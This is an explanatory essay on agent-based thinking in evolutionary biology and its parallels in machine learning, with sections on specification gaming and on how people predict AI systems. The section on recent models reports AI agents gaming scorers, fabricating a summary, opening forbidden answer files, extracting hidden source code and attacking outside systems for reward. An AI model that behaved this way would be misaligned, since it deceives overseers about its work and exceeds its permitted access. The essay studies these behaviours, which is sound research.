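A more familiar way to make the agent cooperate is to have her care about her relatives. J. B. S. Haldane is said to have joked that he would lay down his life for two brothers or eight cousins. If an agent values a full sibling's offspring half as much as her own, cooperating loses her 1 and gains her 1.5, half of her sibling's benefit of 3, whatever her sibling does. By the dominance principle she should cooperate, so this agent correctly predicts what happens in the second population without any unusual reasoning. Hamilton liked this way of looking at evolution partly because it resembles a choice made by an individual.

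But Skyrms shows that adding a relative's offspring to one's own can give the wrong answer. Suppose clones play a game in which the benefit of cooperation depends on what both players do. The first number in each cell is how many offspring a player has, and the number in brackets is the total for both players.

| | Partner defects | Partner cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| Player defects | 2 (4) | 7 (8) |
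| Player cooperates | 1 (8) | 3 (6) |

Clones have the same genes, so an agent who values offspring by their genes should try to maximise the pair's total offspring. That total is highest when exactly one of them cooperates, so she should do the opposite of what her partner does. A biologist who relied on her would predict a population that contains both types. But a clone always does what its partner does, so cooperators have 3 offspring each, defectors have 2, and cooperation takes over. Jeffrey's agent knows that her partner will do whatever she does, so she cooperates, and a biologist who relied on her would predict the outcome correctly.

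Hamilton described the adding rule in 1971 as a simple test for such games. It works in the example he chose, but Skyrms notes that Hamilton's original 1964 paper should have prevented people from treating the rule as a general definition. The corrected method subtracts the help an animal would expect to receive before adding the help it gives, so that nothing counts twice.

Someone who uses the heuristic therefore has to check that the agent's goal is right for the case at hand. There may be no goal that works in every case. Paternotte (2020) applied Okasha and Martens's approach to this question and concluded that individuals probably do not maximise any one general quantity.

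### Risks that a whole type shares

In his 2018 book *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, Samir Okasha argues that most supposed cases of evolution producing irrational behaviour disappear once we give the agent a suitable goal or describe her options better. The philosopher Jonathan Birch works through an exception in his review, *Agents and Goals in Evolution, by Samir Okasha*.

An organism must choose between two lotteries. With equal probability, Lottery A gives it 1 or 9 offspring, and Lottery B gives it 1 or 8. A rational agent that wants offspring chooses A, because the low outcomes are the same and A's high outcome is better.

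Now suppose that some organisms inherit a preference for A and others a preference for B. Each B-type's luck is independent of the others', so in a large population the B-types average 4.5 offspring in every generation. A single event, such as a dry summer, decides the result for all the A-types at once, so they each have 9 offspring in good years and 1 in bad years. After one good year and one bad year, the A-types have multiplied by 9 × 1 = 9, and the B-types by 4.5 × 4.5 = 20.25. Selection favours the B-types, although no individual could have a good reason to prefer B.

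According to Birch, no choice of goal makes such preferences consistent with standard theories of rational choice. He describes the case as a conflict between an organism and its genes. An investor who owns shares in every company in a country might want some of them to move abroad, even if each company that moved lost money, so that one disaster could not ruin them all. A gene with many carriers is like the investor, and each carrier is like one of the companies.

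This might explain why people worry more about plane crashes and epidemics than about driving and diet. The economists Arthur Robson and Larry Samuelson have speculated that humans evolved to fear dangers outside their control because those dangers tend to strike everyone together. As Birch says, nobody yet knows how often animals can choose which type of risk to face, or how they choose when they can.

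### Selection itself is not an agent

The wasp, the cooperator and the organism choosing a lottery are all products of natural selection, but people also describe selection itself as an agent. Darwin wrote in *On the Origin of Species* that natural selection is "daily and hourly scrutinising" every variation, and in later editions he added that he meant this metaphorically. The American philosopher Dennett often wrote about "Mother Nature" in the same way.

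Okasha thinks biologists should give up this second usage because, as *Agential thinking* (Veit, 2021) reports, it encourages people to imagine a directed process that leads to ever fitter and finally perfect organisms. Selection does not reliably maximise anything except under restrictive assumptions. It also has no foresight. An agent can accept a temporary loss to reach a better outcome, but selection removes variants that are less fit now, even if their descendants could have been fitter than anything alive today.

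The giraffe's recurrent laryngeal nerve is a well-known example. The brain and voice box are close together, but the nerve connecting them runs down the neck, loops around a large artery near the heart and comes back up, a detour of several metres. In the giraffe's fish-like ancestors, which had no neck, the same route was nearly direct. As necks grew longer, each small extension of the nerve did little harm. To take the short route, the nerve would have to pass on the other side of the artery, which would require a large change in how the embryo develops. A giraffe with only part of that change would probably have trouble swallowing.

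An engineer would accept some failed prototypes to remove the detour. Selection cannot do this, although chance sometimes carries a small population through a stage of lower fitness.

This doesn't refute the heuristic as Sober defined it, because his agent chooses from a list of traits and the short nerve may never have been on the list. But the person making the prediction has to write the list. If she includes every design she can imagine, she will expect selection to produce some that it can't.

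### Organisms as agents

Dennett calls a more general version of the method the *intentional stance*. The predictor treats something as a rational agent and works out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation and purpose. She then predicts that it will do whatever best serves those wants if those beliefs are true. A thermostat set to 20 degrees in a room at 17 ought to believe that the room is too cold and want it warmer, so she predicts that it will switch on the heating.

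The word "ought" makes this different from mental simulation. Someone who imagined herself in the thermostat's place might wrongly predict that it wants a jumper. Dennett doesn't require the thing to have a mind like the predictor's, and he thinks a thermostat's preferences differ from a person's only in complexity. He considers the intentional stance justified wherever it is useful.

Okasha sets stricter conditions, at least in biology. The main one is *unity of purpose*, which means that all of the thing's traits must contribute to a single goal. An organism usually meets this condition because its heart, eyes and legs all help it to reproduce, but some organisms don't. For example, some house mice carry a stretch of DNA that gets into about 90% of a male's offspring instead of the usual half, even though males with two copies are typically sterile or die young. A biologist who treated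 the mouse as a single agent would not predict that such DNA could spread.

Most groups of animals fail the condition too, because their members compete with each other. Okasha makes an exception for groups that suppress this competition. A honeybee colony may qualify, since the workers eat each other's eggs, which limits competition over reproduction.

Birch opens his review with the Brazilian ant *Forelius pusillus*. Every evening some workers seal the nest from the outside, and the cold kills them before morning. An agent that wanted to survive would stay inside, so the ant's behaviour makes sense only if the biologist gives it a different goal, such as passing on the genes it shares with its sisters.

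Okasha thinks biologists may treat genes as agents for the same reason as organisms, because both have features that seem to serve one purpose. Birch disagrees because the parts of a watch also serve one purpose, yet nobody treats a watch as an agent. He thinks organisms qualify because they also behave flexibly and so face something like real choices, whereas a gene inside a cell does nothing like choosing. He says biologists who write about a gene's "choice" are picturing one version of a gene replacing another across a population, which is hard to visualise any other way.

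An organism can behave like a rational agent without reasoning about fitness. *Goal attributions in biology* separates two meanings of the claim that an animal has a goal. The animal may mentally represent some result and act to bring it about, or its behaviour may simply be a means to survival and reproduction. Stevens (2008) argues in *The Evolutionary Biology of Decision Making* that fully rational decision processes probably do not exist in nature.

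An evolved animal may behave differently from a rational agent when conditions change. Newly hatched sea turtles crawl towards the brightest part of the horizon, which on a dark beach is normally the sea. An agent who wanted to survive would do the same. Near a town, the hatchlings crawl towards the streetlights, where cars run them over, whereas the agent would turn round. Selection gave turtles a rule that used to get them to the sea rather than the goal of getting there. The heuristic is therefore safest for predicting which traits evolve in the conditions that produced them. To predict what an animal will do somewhere new, a biologist needs to know what rule it follows.

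### Godfrey-Smith's warning

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith calls describing evolution in terms of agents and their agendas "something of a trap". In his 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, he grants that it can help biologists make discoveries, but warns that it often misleads them about the foundations of the subject. He also warns that people find it hard to stop once they have started, even if they first meant it as a metaphor.

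Dennett replied in 2011 that he had looked in the book for examples of biologists misled by this way of thinking and found none. Veit agrees that the book needed such examples but sides with Godfrey-Smith on the psychology. He describes lectures in which the neuroscientist Michael Graziano, who is also a ventriloquist, performs with a toy orangutan. The audience know it is a puppet but still can't help feeling that it is aware of them. Veit argues that if people see agents this readily, the same tendency may be why agential thinking seems useful to biologists.

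Gardner defends the practice as ordinary modelling, which leaves out some features of the world to bring out others. According to Veit, Okasha replies that the practice's popularity among biologists doesn't show that it works, especially if it is almost addictive. Okasha's point has some support from the experiment in which imagining a mind in an alarm clock made people more confident that they could predict the clock.

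The jewel wasps are better evidence than any biologist's sense of understanding, because Hamilton's formula makes numerical predictions that could have turned out wrong. They also support a limited version of the heuristic. Hamilton specified the number of mothers, the available choices and the quantity to maximise. Anyone could then check his answer by algebra, without imagining being a wasp.

Group selection comes closest to the bad example that Dennett asked for. Wynne-Edwards compared animal populations to fishing fleets and attributed to them a unity of purpose that he had not shown they had, although the comparison may not have caused his mistake. A biologist who asked what each grouse stood to gain would still have been treating something as an agent, and would probably have noticed the problem.

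## What machine learning finds that people do not expect

The breeders who selected hens and beetles chose what to select for, but the results still surprised them. Similarly, people who train AI systems write the selection criterion themselves and can read every line of it, but they may still not foresee what they will get.

### How training works

A neural network is a long calculation containing many adjustable numbers, its weights. Suppose that an engineer wants a network that can tell photos of cats from photos of dogs. Training goes roughly like this:

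1. The network starts with random weights. It takes in a photo as a list of numbers, multiplies and adds them using its weights, and produces a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the photo shows a cat.
2. A program compares this estimate with the photo's label and calculates the loss, which is large if the network was confident and wrong.
3. For each weight, the program works out whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss. It then moves the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it.
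4. The program repeats this with more photos, often millions of times.

The third step follows a simple rule:

new weight = old weight − *η* × (change in loss / change in weight)

Here *η* is a small number that sets the size of the steps. If raising a weight by 0.001 would raise the loss by 0.002, the fraction is 2. With an *η* of 0.01, the program lowers that weight by 0.02.

The engineer chooses the photos, the labels, the loss and the general layout of the network. She may think of cats as animals with whiskers and pointed ears, but she doesn't specify whiskers or ears in any of the four steps. Any weights that give the right answers for these photos get a low loss, whatever the network is responding to in them.

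Some researchers use an evolutionary algorithm instead. It makes random changes to a population of candidates, scores each one and breeds from the best. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes one such experiment, in which networks had to learn by trial and error which objects were food and which were poison. The experimenters had always alternated food and poison, without realising that this mattered. Some networks evolved to ignore what the objects were and eat every second one. These networks scored highly with almost no internal connections, but they failed once the experimenters shuffled the order.

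This is an example of *specification gaming*, which means scoring well on the stated criterion in a way its designers did not intend. The next three cases are historical and involve far simpler systems than today's.

### Creatures that fell over (1994)

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved animated creatures in a simulated world with gravity and friction. Each creature had a body of connected blocks and a small network that controlled its joints, and both could evolve. Sims wanted the creatures to move across the ground, so he scored them by their average speed over ten simulated seconds. Most people would expect legs or something like a snake, and according to Lehman and colleagues, Sims hoped for that too.

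Sims evolved simulated creatures that were scored on speed, and they became tall and stiff, and fell over. Some added a somersault to keep moving. A tall body starts with potential energy that a fall turns into speed, and the score counted that speed like any other. Falling also takes no coordination, whereas a leg is little use until it pushes at the right moment. To stop this, Sims had to let each creature settle before measuring its speed.

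Peter Krcah later bred similar creatures to jump. He first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, and some evolved into towers that never moved. He then scored them by how high they lifted the block that had started lowest, a score that a motionless tower can't improve. Some of the new creatures did almost ten times better. They had a heavy head on a long pole, and they kicked off and toppled head first, swinging the foot of the pole into the air. Krcah had just closed one loophole and knew there might be others, but he didn't foresee this one.

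### A circuit that uses more than its wires (1996)

Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex evolved a circuit on a real chip that software can rewire (Thompson 1997, *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*). The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone using only 100 simple cells in a corner of the chip.

An engineer would normally time the waves with a clock, but Thompson didn't provide one. Each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, roughly 100,000 times too fast to time the waves by itself. Thompson reports that "many people thought this would not be possible."

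He started with 50 random circuits and scored each by how much its average output voltage differed between the two tones. The best of the first 50 produced a constant 5 volts regardless of the input. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit worked perfectly. At some point, the tone that produced the high voltage had switched. This could happen because the score measured only the size of the difference.

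Thompson then held each cell's output constant in turn to see which ones mattered. The circuit needed only 32 of them. Some of these had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet the circuit worked less well without them. He suggested that they might influence their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic effects, but he didn't establish which.

Human engineers deliberately avoid such effects by dividing a circuit into parts they can understand and limiting how the parts interact. Otherwise they would have to calculate the behaviour of every piece of metal and silicon at once. Thompson's score included no such limits. The cells were designed to do logic, but the evolved circuit used whatever physical effects they produced.

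As a result, the circuit began to make mistakes outside the 10-degree range of temperatures in which it had evolved. When Thompson moved the final population to another part of the chip, the best circuit's score fell by about 7%, although another 100 generations of evolution restored perfect performance.

Thompson's own idea of the task influenced the circuits almost entirely through the score, which he had trouble getting right. An earlier version, which checked only whether the voltage was above or below a threshold, failed because it gave no credit for small improvements. He also had to adjust the formula so that circuits that merely copied the input to the output would score zero, because evolution otherwise got stuck on them.

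### Image patterns that people cannot see (2019)

Someone can alter a photo of a dog so slightly that no person would notice, and a network that normally recognises dogs will classify it as a cat. Researchers call such a picture an *adversarial example*. Most people would guess that the network is faulty, and many researchers thought so too.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, gave a different explanation. They argued that photos contain patterns which people can't make sense of but which are very good clues to what a photo shows. A small alteration can change these patterns while leaving everything a person would notice the same. They called the patterns *non-robust features*, and tested the idea as follows:

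1. Take a photo of a dog and alter it slightly until a trained network calls it a cat.
2. Label the altered photo "cat", although it still looks like a dog to a person.
3. Do the same with a whole collection of photos, changing each into some other class.
4. Train a new network only on these pictures, then test it on ordinary photos.

A person who learned from these pictures would either learn nothing or learn to call dogs cats. But the new network classified ordinary photos well. Since the training pictures labelled "cat" didn't look like cats, it must have learned from the patterns people can't see, and real photos of cats must contain them too.

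*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) describes two versions of the test. In one, the new labels were random, so what a person could see in a picture did not help predict its label. In the other, what a person could see was consistently paired with the wrong label, as if every dog were labelled "cat". The network still learned the invisible patterns.

Ilyas and colleagues also removed these patterns from the training pictures. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), this made networks harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary photos, so the patterns were useful. The network gave the engineer the correct labels she had asked for, so unlike Sims's creatures it was not exploiting a loophole. She would go wrong only if she expected the network to be confused by the same pictures that confused her.

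Later research has qualified the result. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many non-robust features are entangled with features people recognise, and so may be less alien than they look. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* argues that some adversarial examples exploit blind spots in one particular network and don't use non-robust features. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* asks whether people would use these features if they could see them. If so, people and networks differ in this case in what they can perceive, but perhaps not much in how they draw conclusions.

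### Specification gaming in recent models

Lehman and colleagues also describe GenProg, an evolutionary algorithm that repairs faulty software. Researchers gave it a program that sometimes failed to sort numbers, along with tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg changed the program to return an empty list, which passed the tests because an empty list is never out of order.

Recent AI systems do similar things. Their developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, then train it further with *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts tasks, a program or a person gives each attempt a score (the reward), and the training process adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

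Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something its users wouldn't want. In one, the model had to complete tasks stored in files, but one file was empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7, an Anthropic model from 2025, noticed that an article it had to summarise was missing. It read the scoring program, saw that the program checked only the format of the answers, and made up a summary.

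Every leading model tested gamed the specification at least some of the time in most of the settings. In four pairs of models, reinforcement learning had turned the first model into the second, and the second gamed more often in every pair, by between 32% and 170%. The rate roughly quadrupled on coding tasks, which are common in this kind of training, and rose by 43% on other tasks. Part of the increase may reflect greater ability, since some of the earlier models couldn't get far enough into the harder tasks to game them.

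*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine current systems on tasks that implied a duty to work honestly but left an opportunity to cheat. In one task, a model has to use what a photo shows to work out where it was taken, but data attached to the photo reveals where to find a file with the answer. Noticing the clue doesn't count as cheating unless the model then opens the file. Overall cheating rates ranged from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for Grok 4.7. In another task, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it shouldn't look at a colleague's protein designs, but then opened them in its next step.

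This kind of cheating is much less alien than Thompson's circuit. Anyone who imagines taking a hard test with the answers in the next room can easily predict that some people would look. It is harder to predict which models will cheat on which tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated every time when preparing documents for clients but only 2% of the time at board games. GPT-6 Sol cheated every time at creative writing and never when repairing software. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which tested models on 21 games, also found that a model's rate of cheating in one setting does not predict how it behaves in another.

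Small changes to the task also had a large effect on cheating. Models cheated much less when Phan and colleagues asked them to show their chess ability against other players than when asked to beat the best chess programs. Muse Spark 1.3 cheated 41.6% of the time when it ran in its maker's own software and 96.6% of the time in a general-purpose alternative. Telling models not to cheat often helped but didn't reliably stop them.

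Cheating can also make it hard to say what a model is able to do. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half of the time. The model exploited faults in the test environment or used forbidden strategies more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate depended heavily on how METR scored such attempts:

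| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR's usual method gives the first figure, but METR doesn't consider any of the three robust. The estimate changes more than twentyfold depending on whether finding the answer in the source code counts as finishing the task or failing it.

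METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the OpenAI agents that hacked the company Hugging Face in July seemed mainly motivated by understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked.

### The training process and the trained model

A trained model is distinct from the process that adjusted its weights, and it can go on working when nothing is scoring it. These results therefore do not show that the models want reward, even though training rewarded them. Natural selection likewise favoured sea turtles that left more offspring, and the hatchlings it produced crawl towards light.

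The AI researcher Alex Turner made this argument about reinforcement learning in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He restricted it to a common family of methods in which, in the simplest version, each adjustment works like this:

change in weights = *η* × reward × (the direction that makes the chosen action more likely)

The reward determines how strongly training reinforces whatever the network just did. The network doesn't have to receive the reward as an input or represent it.

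Turner imagines a robot whose trainer presses a button to reward it for putting rubbish in a bin. The robot's network is processing rubbish and bins as it works, so the training adjustments strengthen whatever in the network leads from seeing rubbish to picking it up. If the robot later finds out about the button, it has no obvious reason to press it. It may even avoid the button, because it can foresee that pressing it would train it to press the button more and leave more rubbish on the floor.

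Turner argues that it is invalid to infer that training will produce models that aim at reward just because it selects models that get a lot of it. This inference is the usual argument for the opposite view. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, but most people don't make that their main aim. Selecting for reward also selects for whatever reliably accompanies it. If the robot always works in a blue room, it gets every reward in a blue room, but nobody expects it to care about blue walls.

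He also blames the word "reward", which suggests something pleasant that anyone would want more of. People who hear it may imagine how they would feel about a bonus. He proposes "cognition-updater" instead, which sounds like something done to the network.

Turner defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. He grants that training could produce one, for instance if the network already made its decisions by thinking about reward and training strengthened that. He objects to assuming this outcome without a specific account of how it would happen.

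### Replies to Turner

Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, gave such an account in the first comment on the essay. A capable model that chooses the actions it expects to be rewarded will usually earn more reward than one that tries to complete the task, so training should favour it over time. For example, if the people rating a model's answers sometimes prefer a confident mistake to an honest "I don't know", a model that aims at true answers will earn less reward in those cases than one that predicts the ratings. In Christiano's view, training would produce a model that tries to complete the task only if reward matched task completion perfectly, which it rarely does.

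Lukas Finnveden made a similar point, that a model trained on human ratings can almost always do slightly better by working out what the rater will like. Steve Byrnes answered that a small advantage may not be enough, because training methods also favour some networks over others for reasons unrelated to reward. He also thought that a model which came to care about the task early on, and understood its situation, might avoid the experiences that would change its aims. But he would have softened Turner's claim that agents won't try to maximise reward to the claim that they won't *necessarily* try.

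Others thought the mistake Turner criticized in the essay was less common than he believed. Richard Ngo said Turner had put the point far too strongly. Chris van Merwijk said that *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a paper he co-wrote, already contained the main idea.

None of these replies refutes Byrnes's weaker claim that a model's having been rewarded does not by itself show that it wants reward. That inference needs an additional reason, such as Christiano's argument. Turner's own prediction, that models won't mainly seek reward, is less secure. He imagines, in English, the thoughts a network might have and asks which of them training would strengthen, so he too is using something like a human mind as a model. He does so openly, acknowledges that training's adjustments may not correspond to anything people can put into words, and calls the result provisional.

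The recent cheating doesn't settle the dispute. A model that opens an answer file may be seeking reward, trying to finish the task by any means, or repeating habits that training strengthened. All three would look the same in most of these tests. Phan and colleagues mention a more direct experiment. Researchers at Anthropic trained models on deliberately vulnerable tasks, and the resulting agents attacked outside systems in simulations to obtain higher rewards. This suggests that training can produce something close to a reward optimiser, at least when people set out to do it.

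Language models also differ from Turner's robot in that they have read about rewards before reinforcement learning begins. They may therefore already have thoughts about reward that reinforcement learning could strengthen. Turner noted in 2022 that he had not yet analysed this case.

### How common the surprises are

Many trained systems do roughly what their designers wanted. A network trained to transcribe speech usually does so, and researchers don't publish papers just to report that nothing unexpected happened. Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for surprising stories, received 90 submissions and published 32 as a "greatest hits" collection. Such a collection can show that surprises happen in many kinds of system, but not how often.

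In several of these stories, people fixed the problem and then got the result they wanted. After Sims removed the loopholes, his creatures evolved to walk, swim and jump in ways that looked realistic. GenProg repaired programs properly after its users improved the tests.

Studies that count every attempt avoid this problem, but their results can be a poor guide to everyday work. Phan and colleagues built their tasks to offer a chance to cheat, so their figures measure how often models cheat when they have one. Even so, Claude Opus 5.5 had a cheating rate of zero in five of the ten categories. Phan and colleagues warn that a low score shows only that a model didn't take the opportunities they had planned.

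People may also hear about too few surprises. According to Lehman and colleagues, researchers usually treat such results as faults, fix them and never publish them. Readers who do hear about a surprise tend to think they would have seen it coming. Once someone points out that a tall creature can gain speed by falling over, for example, it seems obvious.

Even when a network does what its designer expects, it may not work the way she imagines. If she predicts that it will label ordinary photos of cats correctly, she will probably be right, because she trained it to do that. She can predict this without knowing whether it uses whiskers or a pattern she can't see, but she needs to know which it uses to predict what it will do with an altered photo.

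## Experiments on how well people predict AI systems

Anyone who uses an AI system has to guess when it will be right, for example to decide which of its answers to check. Several research groups have tested how well people make these guesses. Participants usually did better than chance, but they tended to expect the same things to be hard for an AI as for a person.

### Predicting a landing

*Human control redressed* (Kandul, Micheli and colleagues, 2023) compared predictions about a person with predictions about a machine, using a video game in which the player lands a spacecraft on the moon. 119 students in Zurich played 30 rounds themselves and landed safely only about one time in ten. They then watched recordings of 20 landings by a human player and 20 by a neural network that had learned the game through reinforcement learning. Each recording stopped after half to three quarters of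 the flight, and the students predicted whether the spacecraft would land safely. Each pilot landed safely in 60% of its recordings.

Students who knew which pilot was flying got this share of their predictions right:

| | Human pilot | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Safe landings | 69.8% | 61.6% |
| Failed landings | 65.9% | 54.2% |

Other students made the same predictions without knowing who was flying, and the gap was similar, so it seems to come from how the two pilots flew rather than from beliefs about machines. The human pilot usually steadied the spacecraft over the landing pad and then came down. The network tended to come down beside the pad and slide along the ground to it. A student who imagined flying that way herself would probably expect to fail.

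The students' predictions were stronger evidence about the human pilot than about the network. For the human pilot, they predicted success in 69.8% of the safe landings and 34.1% of the failed ones, a ratio of about 2.0. For the network, the figures were 61.6% and 45.8%, a ratio of about 1.3, so their predictions were only weak evidence. When they predicted that the network would fail, it landed safely about half of the time. Someone who always predicted success would have been right about the network slightly more often than the students were.

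The students didn't notice the difference. When asked afterwards how many predictions they had got right, they gave about the same number for both pilots. Students who had played the game better were more confident in their predictions but no more accurate.

The experiment used one game and one network, and the students got no feedback while predicting. Part of the gap may also come from the recordings. A spacecraft that still has to slide to the pad when the recording stops has more left to do, so even a perfect observer might find its landing harder to predict.

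### What people expect an AI to find hard

The economists Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, studied *human projection*, the assumption that what is hard, easy or similar for people is so for an AI system. They describe it with a simple formula:

perceived difficulty for the AI = *λ* × difficulty for people + (1 − *λ*) × actual difficulty for the AI

Here *λ* is between 0 and 1, and it measures how much a person projects. Dreyfuss and Raux derive the formula from a standard rule for combining two pieces of information. Suppose that a woman starts by assuming that a task is about as hard for the AI as it is for people, and that she also has a vague impression of what the AI finds hard. The best way to combine the two is to set

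*λ* = *s*² / (*s*² + *h*²)

where *s* is the typical error in her impression and *h* is how far she expects AI difficulty to differ from human difficulty. If she knows very little about the AI, *s* is large and she relies almost entirely on what is hard for people. This is reasonable as long as she is right about *h*. Like the students who judged how Tom's friend would take his message, she starts from the human case, and she goes wrong if she doesn't move far enough away from it.

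To test whether people project, Dreyfuss and Raux collected 414 multiple-choice problems from international school mathematics tests. They measured how hard each problem was by the share of adults who got it wrong. They gave the same problems to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5, which got 82% right, compared with 67% for the adults. But ChatGPT missed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty, including those that almost every adult could do.

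Next, 911 people each tried ten problems and estimated the percentage chance that ChatGPT had answered each one correctly. Another 222 people did the same for a randomly chosen person.

On average, the forecasts for ChatGPT were very good, at 80%. But they fell from about 90% on the easiest problems to 65% on the hardest, although they should have stayed level. For every 10-point rise in the share of adults who got a problem wrong, forecasts fell by 3.2 points for ChatGPT and 6.5 points for people. So participants overestimated ChatGPT on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones.

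The slope for ChatGPT was about half as steep, which might suggest that people only half projected. Dreyfuss and Raux found that among the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about other people, forecasts about people fell by 3.5 points, almost the same as for ChatGPT, so participants may instead have pictured ChatGPT as a person who is very good at mathematics.

ChatGPT 3.5 is long out of date, and a current model would probably solve nearly all of these problems. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how people form expectations than about where today's models fail.

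### How one answer changes expectations

A teacher should lower her opinion of a student much more after a mistake on an easy problem than after a mistake on a hard one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strong student gets an easy problem wrong 1% of the time and a weak student gets it wrong 20% of the time. The weak student is then 20 times as likely to get it wrong. If the strong student gets a hard problem wrong 50% of the time and the weak student gets it wrong 90% of the time, the weak student is only 1.8 times as likely to get it wrong.

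Dreyfuss and Raux tested whether people predict ChatGPT's performance as they would a person's. About 800 participants forecast how it would do on a very hard problem. They then saw whether it had solved a different problem, which was either very easy or very hard for people, and revised their forecast. Successes raised forecasts more when the other problem was hard, and failures lowered them more when it was easy. Every 10 points of difficulty added 1.6 points to the effect of a success and took 0.8 points off the effect of a failure. Forecasts about people followed the same pattern, with somewhat larger changes. But ChatGPT did equally well at every level of difficulty, so failing an easy problem was no more informative about its other answers than failing a hard one.

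People can make the same error about each other. Dreyfuss and Raux give the example of someone who makes basic grammar mistakes in a foreign language. A native speaker may conclude that this person is poorly educated, because a native speaker who made those mistakes probably would be.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people use a language model's answer to one question to predict its performance on another, across 79 topics and kinds of puzzle. People estimated how likely the model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different one, and could then revise their estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, they didn't change it at all. The researchers therefore looked for pairs that changed people's estimates, and collected 18,972 examples in total.

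The researchers then trained BERT, an older, fairly small language model, to predict when people would revise their estimates. Given one pair of questions that changed people's minds and one that didn't, BERT could tell which was which 81% of the time. People therefore generalise in a fairly regular way. People also seem to revise their estimates more readily after a wrong answer than after a right one.

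Vafa and colleagues use an imaginary example to show how these inferences can make a better model less useful. One model can do only arithmetic. A better model can also do multivariable calculus, but not the single-variable calculus that students learn first. A user who sees the better model solve a multivariable problem may trust it with all her mathematics. If her questions are split equally among the three subjects, it will get a third of them wrong. She would use the first model only for arithmetic, which it always gets right.

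They looked for this effect in eight real models. For each question they scored how well a person's confidence *b* (between 0 and 1) matched the result:

- *b* if the model answered correctly
- *α*(1 − *b*) if it answered wrongly

The higher *α* is, the more a model's score depends on people distrusting its wrong answers. GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models with *α* at 1 but the worst with *α* at 99, which suits someone who uses a model only when she is at least 99% sure of it. GPT-4 answered more questions correctly than the other models, and this raised people's confidence even on the questions it later got wrong.

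This second result is weak evidence because the scores with *α* at 99, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392. BERT also supplied the values of *b*, so no person made these forecasts. The examples are more convincing. Llama-2, a model from Meta, correctly tracked which players had swapped positions in a football match but failed on an almost identical problem. People who had seen the correct answer became more confident that Llama-2 would solve the second one.

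### Choosing between a person and an AI

Wrong expectations matter most when people decide which work to give to an AI. Dreyfuss and Raux cite a 2023 study in which highly trained consultants became less productive with GPT-4 when they misjudged whether it could do a task.

One experiment used two sets of mathematics problems. People got 78% of the "blue" problems right and 23% of the "green" ones, while the AI got 66% of each. For each of 60 problems, participants chose whether a person or the AI should solve it, then saw whether their choice had succeeded. At the end, they decided who should solve ten more problems of each colour. The best decision was to give the blue problems to people and the green ones to the AI.

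Dreyfuss and Raux show mathematically that someone who projects completely can't settle on dividing the work like this. If she sees the AI beat people on the hard problems, she concludes that it has more ability and so must beat them on the easy ones too, and she gives it all the work. She can also settle on giving it none, because then she never sees it succeed.

In the experiment, the AI was named "Morgan" for some participants, with a humanlike logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. For others, it was a "black box" with no name, and the instructions avoided describing it as performing actions.

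| Final decision | "Morgan" (59 people) | "Black box" (58 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Give everything to the AI | 34% | 15% |
| Divide the work correctly | 55% | 73% |
| Anything else | 11% | 12% |

Presenting the AI neutrally, as a black box, seems to have moved people from one particular mistake to the correct decision. It also made them expect less of the AI, so lower trust might explain the change. But the share who made some other choice, such as not using the AI at all, was about the same in both groups.

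Luck may explain some of the mistakes. Someone who gave half of the blue problems to each side would see the AI match or beat people about 30% of the time by chance. But luck affected both groups equally, so it doesn't explain the difference between them. The mistake also lowered scores only slightly, since giving all 20 problems to the AI produces 13.2 correct answers on average, compared with 14.4 for the best division.

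In an earlier run with 309 people, the black box again made people less likely to give everything to the AI, but no more likely to divide the work correctly. Dreyfuss and Raux think many participants hadn't realised which colour was harder for people, so in the second run they described the blue problems as grade-school level and the green ones as high-school level. The evidence that neutral presentation leads to better decisions therefore comes mainly from 117 people.

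### Mistakes that no person would make

Dreyfuss and Raux also studied Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData. Dewey compares each question with a stored list and gives the answer to the closest match. The website's staff have checked these answers, so when Dewey is wrong, it usually gives good advice about a different question.

Suppose a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy. Dewey might explain whether to put the seat in the front or the back of the car, or it might recommend a brand of baby food. Neither answer helps, but a person could more easily make the first mistake. Dreyfuss and Raux found five pairs of real mistakes like these. Parents had rated the two answers in each pair as equally useless, but one as a much more understandable mistake.

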